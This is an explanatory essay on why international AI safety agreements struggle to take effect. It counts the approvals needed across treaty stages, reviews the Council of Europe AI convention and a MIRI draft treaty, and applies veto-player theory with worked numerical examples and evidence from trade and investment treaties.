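# Why multilateral AI safety agreements can fail when many independent clearances are required

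## What an international AI safety agreement must pass through

In an international AI safety agreement, several countries accept common duties or limits on how developers build and release advanced artificial intelligence. No world authority can impose such an agreement, so governments have to negotiate and sign it, legislatures usually have to approve it, regulators have to enforce it, and the companies that train the models have to change what they do. The agreement can fail at any of these steps.

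An international AI safety agreement that needs many approvals is less likely to pass than the odds of any single approval suggest. If it needs ten approvals, each with a 90 percent chance and none affecting another, all ten come through about 35 percent of the time. Real approvals do affect one another, and governments can often ask again after a refusal, so 35 percent is only a starting estimate.

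A *clearance* is one actor's required approval at one decision point, and it is the unit to count. A refusal stops or delays the agreement. A *decision point* is a moment when one or more actors must give a clearance before work can continue. The same parliament may hold clearances at several decision points, such as when it consents to a treaty and again when it votes on the law that applies the treaty at home.

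### From negotiation to amendment

The stages are easier to follow with a particular treaty in mind. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and added one of their own. Their treaty would target *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It would set a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed the threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models) could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

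Such a treaty would begin in *negotiation*, where delegations bargain over a text under instructions from their governments. They could disagree widely on the threshold alone. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add an outright prohibition above that.

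When negotiations end, the participants formally settle the wording, a step called *adoption*. By default, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies much of treaty law, requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text. An international conference can instead adopt a text by a two-thirds vote or choose another rule. Many negotiations run by consensus, which allows one determined delegation to hold up the rest.

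*Signature* alone does not commit a state to join a treaty that needs ratification. Until the state decides whether to join, it must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

*Ratification* is the state's formal consent to be bound, and it usually follows signature and domestic approval, often by a vote in the legislature. The agreement now depends on people who did not write it, some of whom may have won office since the talks began. *Entry into force* is when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. The text normally sets the condition, such as a certain number of ratifications. If it doesn't, the Vienna Convention again requires unanimity by default, so all the negotiating states must have consented to be bound.

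A treaty in force binds states, but in most legal systems it puts no direct duty on companies, so each party needs *domestic law* that lets a regulator demand reports, enter premises and punish violations. Some countries pass this law before they ratify, so the order given here is typical rather than fixed. The next step is *company compliance*. Under the compute treaty, developers would have to count the operations in their training runs, open the large ones to auditors, and halt a run when instructed.

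*Inspection* checks compliance with the agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count compute than to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the tests for danger are immature. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Safety Institute acknowledged in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

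Because these tests are so uncertain, much depends on who carries the burden of proof. Among the researchers in the review, Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous before intervening, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. After an inconclusive test, the model would go ahead if officials carry the burden but be stopped if the developer does. Negotiators would have to settle this too, and companies will probably care which rule they choose.

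*Amendment*, a change to the treaty after its adoption, may be the most frequent stage for an AI agreement. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given model requires, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective each year. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least annually to review the threshold, and Heim and Koessler, writing about compute thresholds in general, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If each revision needed ratification, the treaty would have to go back to the same legislatures repeatedly. Members could also end up with different limits, because under the Vienna Convention's default an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Drafters can avoid this by letting a committee or an agency adjust the threshold. The European Union's AI Act does something similar, with the EU AI Office responsible for revisions. But states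 have to accept that arrangement at the outset, and some will hesitate to approve a limit that others can later change.

### Three meanings of success

People who ask whether an agreement will work may mean whether it will enter into force, whether the parties will comply with it, or whether the danger that prompted it will fall. A probability estimated for one of these outcomes can be badly wrong for another.

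Suppose the compute treaty needs forty ratifications and gets them all from states with no frontier developers. It enters into force and all forty comply without effort, while the companies training the most capable models carry on as before. Even if the states with frontier developers ratify and their companies stay within the treaty's threshold, the danger may still grow if algorithmic progress has made that threshold outdated.

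The three outcomes do not always occur in order, either. States sometimes comply with a treaty that has not entered into force, and danger can fall for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, such as a technical advance that makes models easier to control.

The outcomes also depend on different people. Entry into force depends on the governments and legislatures that ratify. Compliance also depends on regulators, companies and inspectors. A fall in danger requires all of this and a suitable limit, which no number of approvals can guarantee. It is also the hardest of the three outcomes to observe, because an accident that the limit prevented leaves no trace. Anyone who estimates the chance of success should specify which outcome they mean.

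### Who must approve each kind of agreement

Not every agreement goes through every stage. Governments and companies can choose among several forms, which differ mainly in who has to consent.

| Form | Who must approve | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The government and, usually, the legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting | Binds the states that ratify |
| Executive agreement | The president or government, acting on powers it already holds. Some agreements also need an ordinary majority in the legislature | Binds the state |
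| Political declaration | The leaders or ministers who endorse it | None. Breaking it costs reputation |
| Company pledge | The company's own management | Usually none. The company can revise it |

"Executive agreement" is chiefly an American term for an international agreement that the president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. It is distinct from a treaty only in domestic law and is equally binding internationally, although a later president may find it easier to abandon.

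A political declaration does not need ratification, but each government that joins must still agree to the words. Companies and civil society groups attend most international meetings on AI, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, in negotiating and in carrying out even non-binding commitments.

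Company pledges need the fewest approvals. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing their models for some dangerous capabilities, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the companies' risk management policies refer to such capabilities. No legislature had to approve the testing or the policies, and a company can usually rewrite a policy it adopted on its own authority.

### What exists on AI in December 2026

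Governments have so far relied on lighter, non-binding forms of agreement. At the first AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, they issued a declaration that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Further summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, which shows that important governments can reject even a text without legal force.

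Both returned for the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit (2026), in New Delhi in February. The official list of endorsers of its declaration has 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives the total as 91 countries and organisations. The endorsers "take note" of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on access to AI, and they describe most of the other initiatives in the text as "voluntary". On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not limit what anyone may build, so its broad support is weak evidence about how many of the same governments would approve a binding limit. The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications'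 *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The United Nations has two standing bodies on AI, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested parties for up to two days a year. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, so an agreement covering military systems would need another forum.

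The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report also notes that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Slow approvals make that problem worse.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technologies, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging convergence:

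- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
- the need for cooperation, since no government can govern AI alone

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, reviews the statements that delegations submitted and finds very little about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. It considers universal access to the technology the theme most likely to yield commitments. Delegations also differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention rights.

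The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have the harder task of holding consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priority areas. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy in September 2027, which may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) cites the first co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

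The General Assembly adopted its resolution by consensus, yet the Trump administration later objected to the panel and to how the UN had picked its members. The Inquirer quoted a US representative as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. A government that consents at one decision point may therefore still object at the next. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a rift between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which also have a separate dialogue.

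There is no binding international limit on frontier AI. The closest thing is the EU's AI Act, which imposes specific duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But it is the law of one regional bloc, and it doesn't cap what developers may build. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Many people have called for something stronger. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, by the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), pressed for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Later that month, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, a treaty that would establish general rules and institutions and could leave detailed limits for later. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that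 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a safety pause but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help.

On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. Participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's formal outcome was a call for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

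These are all requests to start work on an agreement. No binding limit on frontier AI has been adopted, so there are no signatures, ratification votes or compliance records to study. Any figure for its chance of success is a forecast that must draw on theory and on what happened to treaties about other dangers.

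## Listing the clearances an agreement needs

An analyst can list the clearances by going through the stages in order, from negotiation to amendment, and asking who has to act at each one before work can go on. The analyst can then ask what happens if they do nothing, and whether anyone else could act in their place.

Inaction is easy to overlook because people tend to picture a refusal as a vote against. Under some rules a proposal fails unless everyone approves it, so a government too distracted to respond blocks it. Under others a proposal takes effect unless somebody objects, so the same government lets it through, even though it may hold a veto in both cases.

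When a clearance on the list has a substitute, the agreement needs only one of the two. If a president cannot win over the Senate but can lawfully proceed another way, the Senate's refusal delays the agreement and perhaps makes it less durable, though the agreement may survive.

The list also needs a consistent level of detail. The US Senate has 100 members but counts as one actor, since no single senator's vote is required. A committee chair who can keep a treaty off the Senate floor may need a separate entry. Analysts usually know one country's procedures much better than the others'. If they list every committee there but only "the government" elsewhere, that country will look like the main obstacle.

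### Consent in the United States, China and the European Union

In the United States, the Senate's two-thirds rule lets 34 senators defeat a treaty if all 100 vote. The House of Representatives doesn't vote on the treaty itself, but it does vote on any law or spending the treaty requires. After the Senate consents, the president still has to ratify the treaty and may decide not to.

The Senate vote comes at the end of a long process. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) describes the earlier steps. Officials first analyse the treaty and any legislation it would require, and the president then sends it to the Senate with a letter that usually endorses it. The Foreign Relations Committee has to report it to the full Senate, and Senate leaders have to find time for a debate. On average, a multilateral treaty takes about two years to reach the Senate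 and another two to complete ratification. The United States never ratifies a quarter of the multilateral treaties it signs.

Some stalled treaties have had enough votes to pass. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea convention to the Senate in 1994, and at times more than two thirds of senators supported it, but the Senate never consented. Kelley and Pevehouse attribute such cases partly to the floor time that treaties take up. A few determined opponents can prolong a debate, and Senate leaders would rather spend those days on domestic bills. Presidents seem to make a similar calculation, since they were less likely to send a treaty to the Senate when they had more support in Congress. This fits the theory, because a president with a supportive Congress has more domestic laws to pass.

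An estimate of an AI treaty's chances based only on whether 67 senators favour it will therefore be too high. Delay isn't inevitable, though. In 2003 the Senate consented to the admission of new NATO members about two months after signature, and it might move as quickly on an AI treaty that senators considered urgent.

An executive agreement does not need the Senate's two-thirds vote. If it needs approval from Congress, as most large trade deals have, a simple majority in both houses is enough. This reduces the number of votes needed in the Senate but also requires the House's approval. The reduction may be small, because opponents of an ordinary bill can usually delay it until 60 senators vote to end debate. Trade deals have often avoided such delays under special rules that Congress agreed to in advance.

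How much the executive route helps depends on what the agreement would do. A president could probably arrange to exchange test results with another government under existing powers. A cap on training runs would probably need a new statute, because a president cannot appropriate money and has limited power to impose new duties on companies. Congress would then still be on the list, but it would have to pass a law instead of consenting to a treaty.

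China's constitution divides treaty-making among three institutions. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, roughly 170 legislators who usually meet every two months, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The president then ratifies them in line with the committee's decision.

China's 1990 law on treaty procedure specifies which agreements must go to the Standing Committee, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law and those whose parties have made ratification a condition. The foreign ministry and any other ministry concerned submit the text to the State Council, which examines it and passes it to the Standing Committee. State Council approval can be enough for less important agreements. A binding limit on frontier AI would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, which could also pass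 the domestic law to enforce it.

China formally requires several clearances, but the Communist Party's leaders direct all these institutions, and the Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty that the leaders want. It may therefore come off the list by absorption, the rule that a body adds no obstacle if it never blocks what the others accept. The main uncertainty is what the leaders want, and a signature doesn't show that. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has not ratified it.

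The European Union can join a treaty in its own name where its members have given it the power to do so. Normally the European Commission proposes joining and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, decides. The European Parliament must consent first in several cases, including when the treaty covers matters on which it shares the power to legislate. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of the member states with at least 65 percent of the population, so no single government can block a decision. On some subjects, including most of foreign and security policy, the Council must decide unanimously, which gives each government a veto.

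Some treaties also cover matters that remain with the member states. Lawyers call these *mixed agreements*, and the member states normally ratify them too, each under its own constitution. In Belgium, the regional parliaments also have a say. National security remains largely a national matter in the EU, so a treaty that covered military AI would probably be mixed. The EU could count as two clearances under one treaty and thirty or more under another, and negotiators would need to know which before comparing designs.

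### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI is a useful test of the procedure because it has final clauses and a ratification record. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. It gained ten signatories that day, including the EU, Britain and the United States. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026. The latest, Albania, signed in June.

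The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). It has one, from the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch database showed no other ratification in October, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists none for November.

The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, 15 of which have signed. The EU's ratification counts towards the required five but not towards these three, because the EU is not a member. A three-month waiting period follows the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived on 10 February 2027, the period would end on 10 May and the convention would enter into force on 1 June.

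No single one of the 21 signatories can block the convention from entering into force. If the United States never ratifies, the convention can still take effect if enough others do. A list of clearances should therefore have one line for "any four more signatories, at least three of them members" and, under it, the national procedures of the signatories most likely to ratify. Listing all 21 as necessary would make the convention look far harder to bring into force than it is.

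Even so, 27 months after opening for signature, the convention is four ratifications short. It sets no deadline, and a signatory that does nothing faces no penalty. The EU's case suggests that the slow pace may reflect low priority more than opposition. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented the following year by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite this broad support, the EU took twenty months from signature to ratification, even though it had already passed the AI Act, through which it will apply the convention to companies.

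No EU member state has signed separately, so the EU's consent has so far stood in for that of 27 countries.

The rules for amending the convention are much stricter. The organisation's Committee of Ministers has to approve a change, and every party must then accept it before it takes effect, so the convention becomes harder to change as more parties join. This may not matter much for a statement of general principles, but it could make a treaty unworkable if the parties need to revise its compute threshold every year.

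The convention's limited scope has probably also shortened the list of clearances. The text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". These exceptions give defence ministries and frontier developers less reason to resist the treaty, but also leave most frontier model training outside it.

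### The MIRI draft agreement

The form of a limit also affects who has to approve what. One proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, from Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would sort AI development by whether its risk is "tolerable" or "unacceptable". Someone would have to judge each case, which adds a clearance that a limit based on a count of operations avoids. Some of the proposals also include a joint laboratory, which would add more clearances because governments would have to agree on who runs it and who pays for it.

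In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that goes into more detail about who decides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with specific exceptions, and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the upper limit.

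The draft is open to every state but gives control to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree before the Council can act. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work, and either Council member can veto its decisions.

| Decision | Who must agree | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Director-General | The United States and China | The post stays empty |
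| Adopt the budget | The United States and China | There is no budget |
| Change a threshold by the ordinary route | The technical body, with no veto from either country | The change stands |
| Keep an emergency change to a threshold beyond 30 days | The United States and China | The change lapses |
| Start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | A US inspector and a Chinese inspector, in writing | The run cannot start |
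| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | The United States and China | There is no inspection |
| Amend the treaty | The United States and China | The text stays as it is |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten a threshold immediately, but the tighter limit lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. By the ordinary route, the new threshold stays in force if neither government objects. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. They would restrict research to slow this trend, but if it continued, the limit might have to fall every year as well. Ten annual reductions would then require twenty approvals from Washington and Beijing by the emergency route, but none by the ordinary route as long as neither objected.

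The inspection rule looks like a weakness because both Council members must agree to a challenge inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. The MIRI draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty council's members vote against it within twelve hours. The draft partly compensates by having the United States and China run their own intelligence efforts and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. These measures may reveal a hidden data centre, but they don't give anyone the right to enter it.

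The draft's fifteen articles don't specify what brings the agreement into force, so counting the clearances requires an assumption. Suppose it is a treaty that both the United States and China must ratify. In each country, the leadership has to agree and a legislative body has to consent. Under the draft, each party is also expected to enact whatever laws it needs to punish violations, which adds a decision in each country and makes six clearances in all. Before the new institutions can work, both governments must also agree on a Director-General and on a budget, which adds four more and brings the total to ten.

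This total excludes inspectors' approvals of training runs, because a refusal stops the run but not the agreement. A blocked run does little harm to a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training. A blocked inspection or a lapsed threshold does more damage. Decisions about inspections and thresholds come up repeatedly, so they need a separate count for each year the agreement is in force.

Other states can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on the Council, so they add no vetoes when they join. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the agreement flexible. If the Council expands, each new member receives a veto.

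Only two countries, then, may matter for entry into force, but the list grows if success means reducing the danger. Scher and colleagues expect that a US-China halt without enforcement elsewhere would probably last only a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. They think most states would join under pressure from the two powers, but acknowledge that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if it serves their interests. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may be unable to sign because of its disputed status. The draft's commentary suggests a special arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections. The chip controls could hardly work without Taiwan's cooperation, even though that cooperation would not appear on a list of ratifications.

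Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The agreement would take ten decisions, one for each clearance, and this list does not estimate how likely any of them is.

### Three illustrative designs

Three imaginary agreements make it easier to see how the number of clearances affects the chance of success.

Design A is an accord between the United States and China. In each country, it needs the consent of the political leadership, the body that must fund or enact it, and the leading AI developers, counted as one group. It resembles the core of the MIRI draft but combines treaty approval with domestic law, leaves out the Council's first decisions, and adds the developers.

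Design B has eight states, perhaps those with advanced developers or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each state must give two clearances, one from its leadership and one from its legislature. The agreement also needs clearance from four industry groups, for example American developers, Chinese developers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers.

Design C extends the same arrangement to 28 states, the number of countries that endorsed the declaration at the first AI summit in 2023. The number of industry groups stays at four because most of the additional states have no frontier developers.

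| Design | States | Clearances from states | Clearances from industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| C | 28 | 56 | 4 | 60 |

These counts are illustrative, and no government has proposed these agreements. The totals treat every clearance as necessary, but a rule like the Council of Europe's would not require them all. The totals also depend on the agreement's legal form. If 20 of the 28 states in Design C were EU members and joined only through the EU, their clearances would be replaced by one from the Council of the EU and one from the European Parliament, and the total would fall from 60 to 22. If the agreement were mixed, those 20 states would also have to ratify it themselves, and the total would rise to 62.

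## Finding which clearances can actually block it

The totals for Designs A, B and C count every clearance equally. In practice, some of the actors who grant these clearances could stop an agreement, while others would approve anything the rest had accepted. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know what each actor wants as well as what it has the power to refuse.

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of who can block a policy change in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and extended it in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). A *veto player* is a person or body whose consent is necessary to change the *status quo*, the policy that stays in place if there is no agreement. A parliament that votes on both a treaty and the law applying it is one veto player, even though it gives two clearances.

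Tsebelis wanted to compare how easily different countries can change their laws, but the reasoning also works for treaties. Change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move further apart. The difficulty also depends on their cohesion, which is how much the members of a parliament or party agree with one another. These factors determine the *winset*, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. No agreement is possible if the winset is empty, and only small changes are possible if it is small.

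### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 100 for how strictly a treaty limits frontier AI, where 0 means no limit and 100 means a complete halt. The status quo, a mixture of voluntary promises and regional law, is at 10. Each veto player has an *ideal point*, the level of strictness it likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point.

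If the status quo is 10, a player with an ideal point of 30 will accept any policy less than 20 points from that ideal, which means anything between 10 and 50. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) gives the general rule that a player with ideal point *x* accepts policies between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*. A player at 40 therefore accepts anything between 10 and 70, and a player at 70 accepts everything above 10. Together, the three players can agree on anything between 10 and 50, the same range that the player at 30 accepts alone.

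The effect of a fourth player depends on where it stands:

| Fourth player's ideal point | What the fourth player accepts | What all four accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 50 |
| 20 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | Nothing |

The most reluctant player matters more than the number of players. Adding one government with an ideal point of 5 would eliminate the range, whereas adding fifty with ideal points above 30 would not narrow it.

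The number of players still matters when nobody knows their positions, because each additional player might be the reluctant one. If ideal points were spread evenly and independently over the scale, each player would have a 10 percent chance of being below 10 and blocking any stricter policy, so every player added would lower the chance of agreement. An analyst who knows the players' positions can ignore most of them and rely less on the count.

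The scale also helps to explain why the effect of cohesion depends on the voting rule. Suppose the 100 members of a senate have ideal points spread evenly from 1 to 100. Under simple majority rule, a proposal for a stricter limit needs 51 votes, so it must win the vote of the senator at 50, who accepts anything up to 90. Under a two-thirds rule it needs 67 votes, so it must also win the vote of the senator at 34, who accepts nothing above 58. If all the senators had ideal points close to 50, the two-thirds rule would make little difference. Tsebelis concludes that cohesion makes change easier when a body needs a supermajority. Under simple majority rule, a divided body can be easier to move, because different proposals can attract different majorities.

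The winset contains the possible agreements, and which one the players choose depends partly on who makes the proposal. If the player at 70 can make a final offer to the other two, it will propose something just below 50. In the same position, the player at 30 would propose 30. Legislatures usually vote on a treaty that negotiators have already written, so the negotiators have the proposer's advantage as long as they judge correctly what the legislature will accept.

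### Players who refuse an improvement

The example assumes that a player accepts any improvement on the status quo. Ganghof doubts that politicians always behave this way. An opposition party may reject a reasonable compromise because voters would give the government the credit. It will then cooperate only if the policy is much closer to its ideal point.

Suppose each of the three original players accepts a policy only if it is at most 60 percent as far from the player's ideal point as the status quo is. The player at 30 is 20 points from the status quo, so it accepts only policies within 12 points of its ideal, from 18 to 42. The player at 70 is 60 points from the status quo, so it accepts only policies within 36 points of its ideal, which means 34 or higher. The shared range shrinks from 10–50 to 34–42.

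If the player at 70 becomes more demanding and lowers its figure to 40 percent, it will reject anything below 46. No agreement is then possible, even though all three players want a stricter limit than the status quo. A government that favours a near-total halt to frontier AI could block a modest treaty in this way. An analyst looking for potential vetoes should therefore check the most ambitious players as well as the most reluctant.

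A single scale also leaves out bargains across issues. Ganghof points out that even a large number of veto players could agree easily if they cared about different things. A government that dislikes a limit on training might accept it in return for better access to chips. So the player at 5 is an obstacle to a treaty about strictness alone, but perhaps not to a broader deal.

### Removing absorbed clearances from Design B

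The player at 60 changed nothing because its ideal point lay between those of the players at 40 and 70. Tsebelis shows that a player in such a position never reduces what the others can agree on, wherever the status quo is. The absorption rule is based on this result.

In France, for example, the president can refuse to sign government decrees, but this power adds no obstacle when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign some of its decrees. The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto.

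Eight of Design B's 20 clearances come from legislatures. Suppose that in six of those eight states the government controls the legislature, as a single-party government with a disciplined majority usually does. Those six legislatures will not reject a treaty that their governments support, so they can be left out, which reduces the count from 20 to 14.

The government has to control the specific vote that ratification requires. A government with 55 percent of the seats can pass an ordinary law but may lose a vote that requires two thirds. It may also control one chamber but face a hostile majority in the other, as has often happened in Germany. Elections can also make a clearance able to block the agreement again. If two of the six governments lost their majorities between signature and ratification, the number of clearances that could block it would rise to 16.

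If three parties govern in coalition and each can bring down the government, an analyst who lists "the government" as one veto player may be missing two others. The extra veto players add an obstacle only if one party is more reluctant than the others, so the analyst needs to know each party's position on the treaty.

Absorption also applies to only one proposal at a time. If China's leaders wanted both the MIRI treaty and the law enforcing it, the legislature's two clearances would come off the list, leaving eight of the ten. The decisions on a Director-General and a budget would remain, because a government can support the treaty and still dislike the candidate.

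Whether to count the four industry groups is less clear. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, do not count interest groups as veto players, because such groups influence policy through the leaders and parties that depend on them. On that view, Design B would need only ten clearances to enter into force, though companies would still matter for compliance.

### What an AI incident could change

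A serious AI incident could enlarge the winset by making the status quo less acceptable. If an accident revealed that existing safeguards offer almost no protection, keeping them would be about as bad as having no limit, so the status quo would in effect move from 10 to 0. The player at 30 would then accept a limit of up to 60 instead of 50, and the player at 20 up to 40 instead of 30. Even the player at 5 would accept a limit of up to 10, which would restore the protection everyone thought they had.

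An incident could also change what the players want. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government in Britain, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what tax rates would achieve. If such a shock brings the veto players within a country to the same view, their number may no longer matter. On the AI scale, an incident that moved the player at 5 to 25 would make a limit of up to 40 acceptable, even with the status quo still at 10.

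But governments may react differently to the same accident. If one wanted to halt development and another wanted to build defensive AI faster, they would disagree more than before. The alarm would also have to last long enough to influence ratification. The United States usually takes so long to ratify that an incident could help negotiators finish a text but have little influence by the time the Senate votes.

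### Evidence from other treaties

Trade agreements provide the strongest evidence that veto players make international agreement less likely. Mansfield and colleagues studied agreements in which countries lower trade barriers for one another. Their data covered 194 countries from 1950 to 1999 and contained 339,910 observations, each for one pair of countries in one year. They used logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of an event, and controlled for factors including democracy, existing trade, economic size, alliances and distance.

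The index of veto players rises when other branches of government can check the executive, and rises further when rival parties control those branches. When one country's score went from the average to the highest in the data, the predicted chance of an agreement fell by more than half, and when both countries' scores did, it fell by more than three quarters. These are relative declines from a low base, since only about 0.7 percent of country pairs joined an agreement in a typical year.

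In the theoretical part of their study, as in the worked example, an extra veto player reduces the room for agreement only if it is more protectionist than the existing ones. Side payments do not change this, because a government will pay no more than it gains from the agreement, and each new opponent may want a payment.

Mansfield and colleagues could not observe every veto player's views on trade, so they ran a simulation to see whether the number of players would still predict failure. They created 500 imaginary countries with one to six veto players each, gave every player a random position and paired the countries. A pair could agree only if the status quo was outside the range of all their players' positions. Agreement became less likely as the number of players rose. Under these rules, a pair with two players in total can agree two thirds of the time, a pair with six about 29 percent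 of the time, and a pair with twelve about 15 percent.

Veto players also seem to slow agreements that governments have already signed. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, examined 2,595 bilateral investment treaties involving 176 states from 1959 to 2007. These treaties protect companies from one country that invest in the other. Nearly 80 percent had entered into force by the end of that period, most within five years of signature, but one that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still not in force 47 years later.

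Haftel and Thompson scored each country's formal ratification requirements from 0, for no legislative approval, to 3, for a supermajority. Both countries had to ratify, so they used the higher of the two scores, assuming that the country with the harder procedure would determine the timing. They then used a Cox model, which estimates the chance that a treaty still waiting at a given moment will enter into force next.

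This chance fell by more than 25 percent when the formal requirements were one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) above average. The same increase in broader political constraints, including those from courts and regional governments, reduced it by about 8 percent. The model predicted that almost all treaties would be in force within five years if neither country required legislative approval, but only about half would be if the harder of the two countries' procedures required a majority in each of two chambers.

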